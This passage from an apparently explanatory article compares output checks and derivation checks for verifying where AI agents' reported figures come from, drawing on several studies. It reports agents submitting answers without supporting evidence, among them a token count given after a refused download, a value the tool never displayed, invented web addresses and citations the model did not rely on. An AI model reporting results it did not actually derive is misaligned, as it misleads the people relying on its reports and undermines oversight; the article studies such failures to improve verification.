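Often no independent source exists, or the available one isn't enough to settle the question. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) tested agents that extract figures from the datasheets of electronic components, and used laboratory equipment to check whether the datasheets were right. They could settle only 2 of 37 claims this way. Most of the others required either conditions the equipment could not create, such as a fixed temperature, or a more accurate reference instrument.

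If the source is right but the tool misreads it, as with the smudged receipt, the obvious remedy is to compare the entry with the original. A company with thousands of receipts could instead run two different text-recognition programs and have a person check the scans where they disagree. This would miss smudges that cause both programs to make the same error.

An agent can also read the wrong document correctly. In another test, Ye and Lin made the tools return either nothing or a different component's datasheet. Agents answered in only 8 of 100 runs, but 6 of those 8 answers accurately reported what the wrong datasheet said. In one, Claude answered a question about a light sensor by copying a row about a motor driver. A rule that checks only whether the agent opened and searched a document would pass all six. Searching the intended datasheet for the agent's quotation exposes the problem,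 because the quotation isn't there.

### Numbers that match by chance

To measure how often a chance match can fool a grounding check, Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of numbers in agents' papers so that they were certainly wrong, then searched the agents' files for the altered values. They found matches for 88% of them. Searching for the original values also found matches for 87% to 95% of the numbers that human reviewers had judged unsupported. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries in the files, and the entry closest in context was a configuration setting.

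Their remedy compares labels as well as values. A number scores higher if the words around it in the paper also occur in the label of the matching entry, as when a sentence about "half-chain entropy" matches an entry named `half_chain_entropy_bits`. The program then repeats the search with ten nearby values, which for 0.4583 range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It accepts the number only if its score reaches a fixed minimum and is higher than that of every nearby value.

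The two parts catch different errors. With label comparison, reviewers could trace 92% of accepted numbers, up from 77% without it. Using nearby values cut the acceptance rate for deliberately wrong numbers from 18.9% to 1.3%.

Identifiers need stricter treatment. In Jeffries's archive, documents and scanned pages had separate numbering, but nearly every document number was also the number of an unrelated scan. Agents that needed a scan number often gave a document number, and the system returned a real but irrelevant page. Clearer labels lowered the error rate only from 100% to 94%. Software that rejects a document number where a scan number belongs would prevent the error whether or not the agent understood the difference.

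### What the run record leaves out

A derivation check cannot be better than the record it uses. Ye and Lin found that software connecting their agent to one model had silently discarded the model's reasoning. The run finished normally and its answers were correct, so only the empty field in the record revealed the loss.

In *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under security restrictions, an agent had to download a dataset and count its tokens. The server refused the download, and the record contains no successful retrieval or count. The agent still submitted the expected number, 79586. It probably remembered the number from training, but the record can't prove that. If there were any doubt that the record was complete, an honest run with a missing entry could also explain the evidence.

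Numbering the calls as the tools log them makes gaps in the log visible. A run with a gap should count as undecided and can be repeated. Otherwise, missing evidence can easily be mistaken for a good result. In the live service that Ye and Lin describe, the source check raises a flag only if the search itself breaks down. It raises no flag when the search works but doesn't find the quotation, so the absence of flags isn't evidence that the quotations are genuine.

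Some products don't let outsiders log the agent's tool calls. For these, Basu suggests opening every cited web page and repeating the calculations. This method caught 78.4% of invented web addresses. It tests whether the evidence exists and supports the answer, but it can't show whether the agent ever looked at that evidence.

Even a complete record does not show whether the model relied on a source it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that can already name Berlin as the capital of Germany, finds a document with the same answer, and cites it without having needed it.

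Rewarding correct answers does not seem to reduce this. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained this way with the models they started from, on four datasets. Only one of the twelve differences was statistically clear, and it was an increase of 3.0 percentage points in citations of this kind. The model's written reasoning is not conclusive evidence of how it derived the answer, and replaying the run with a changed document gives only partial evidence. If the user only needs the name of the capital, checking the answer is easier and good enough.

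### Rejecting sound work

Derivation checks also reject work that they should accept. *Gym-Anything* (2026) used a model with a checklist to look for shortcuts in about 3,000 runs of an agent that operated ordinary desktop software. The model flagged 21 high-scoring runs, and a manual review found that 6 of the flags were wrong, including all 3 on runs with a perfect score. In another false alarm, the agent never wrote the report that a database task required, and the checklist treated the missing report as a sign of fabricated figures, although the agent had invented nothing.

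Other flags were correct under the rules but would be a mistake in a different setting. An agent had to use a statistics program to find the probability of at least 8 cases of a disease when 3.6 were expected. It mistyped 3.6 as 3.1.16, and the program displayed 0.9999998. The agent reported 0.0307893, which is right, but the program had never displayed that number. The answer should be rejected in a test of whether agents can operate the program. If an epidemiologist only wanted the probability, rejection would lose her a correct answer, though she should still be told that it did not come from the program. Stating in the task whether the tool is compulsory would resolve this, just as clearer rules about sources reduced CAISI's false alarms.

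Strict matching produces far more false rejections. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program accepted 23% of the results in agents' papers. In two samples of the results it did not accept, reviewers could trace most of them (57% and 72%), so a rejection did not prove an error. Many of these results came from sentences with several numbers, where the words around each number matched its source less closely.

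A language model that judged the same evidence recognised nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, while the program accepted 7. In the sample that allowed a fair comparison, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable. It is sensible to accept the numbers that both accept and have a person look at the rest.

False rejections matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose 50 of a company's 5,000 entries are invented, and a check flags all 50 along with 2% of the sound ones. That adds 99 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the flags are wrong, and automatically deleting every flagged entry would remove more sound entries than invented ones.

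A check can also reject a source because nobody listed it. If the employee asks for her total in euros, the agent needs an exchange rate, which is not on any of the receipts. A check that permits only the scanned receipts would reject the conversion, even if the rate came from her own bank. The recomputing stage in the fault study made a related mistake. When the answer was a converted total, it misidentified the calculation the task required and objected to some correct answers. In both cases, the check should return its objection with the reason, so that the agent can name its source or the employee can add it to the list.

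### The two checks compared

In the table, the output check compares the result with a reliable answer obtained separately, and the derivation check compares the result with the run record and a list of permitted sources.

| Failure | Output check | Derivation check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value that is wrong | Catches it | Catches it, unless the number matches something by chance |
| Invented value that happens to be right | Misses it | Catches it, unless the number matches something by chance |
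| Right value from a forbidden source | Misses it | Catches it |
| Required look-up skipped, result correct | Misses it | Catches it, if the rules require the look-up |
| Correct calculation on truncated data | Catches it | Misses it without a count of the expected records |
| Legitimate source that is wrong | Catches it, if the separate answer doesn't share the error | Misses it |
| Genuine source that the tool misread | Catches it | Misses it |
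| Genuine number attached to the wrong item | Catches it | Misses it if it compares only values, and often catches it if it also compares labels |
| Incomplete run record | Not affected | Cannot decide |
| Correct answer from memory with a suitable citation | Misses it | Misses it, unless someone replays the run with a changed source |
| Sound result from an unlisted source or method | Accepts it | Wrongly rejects it |
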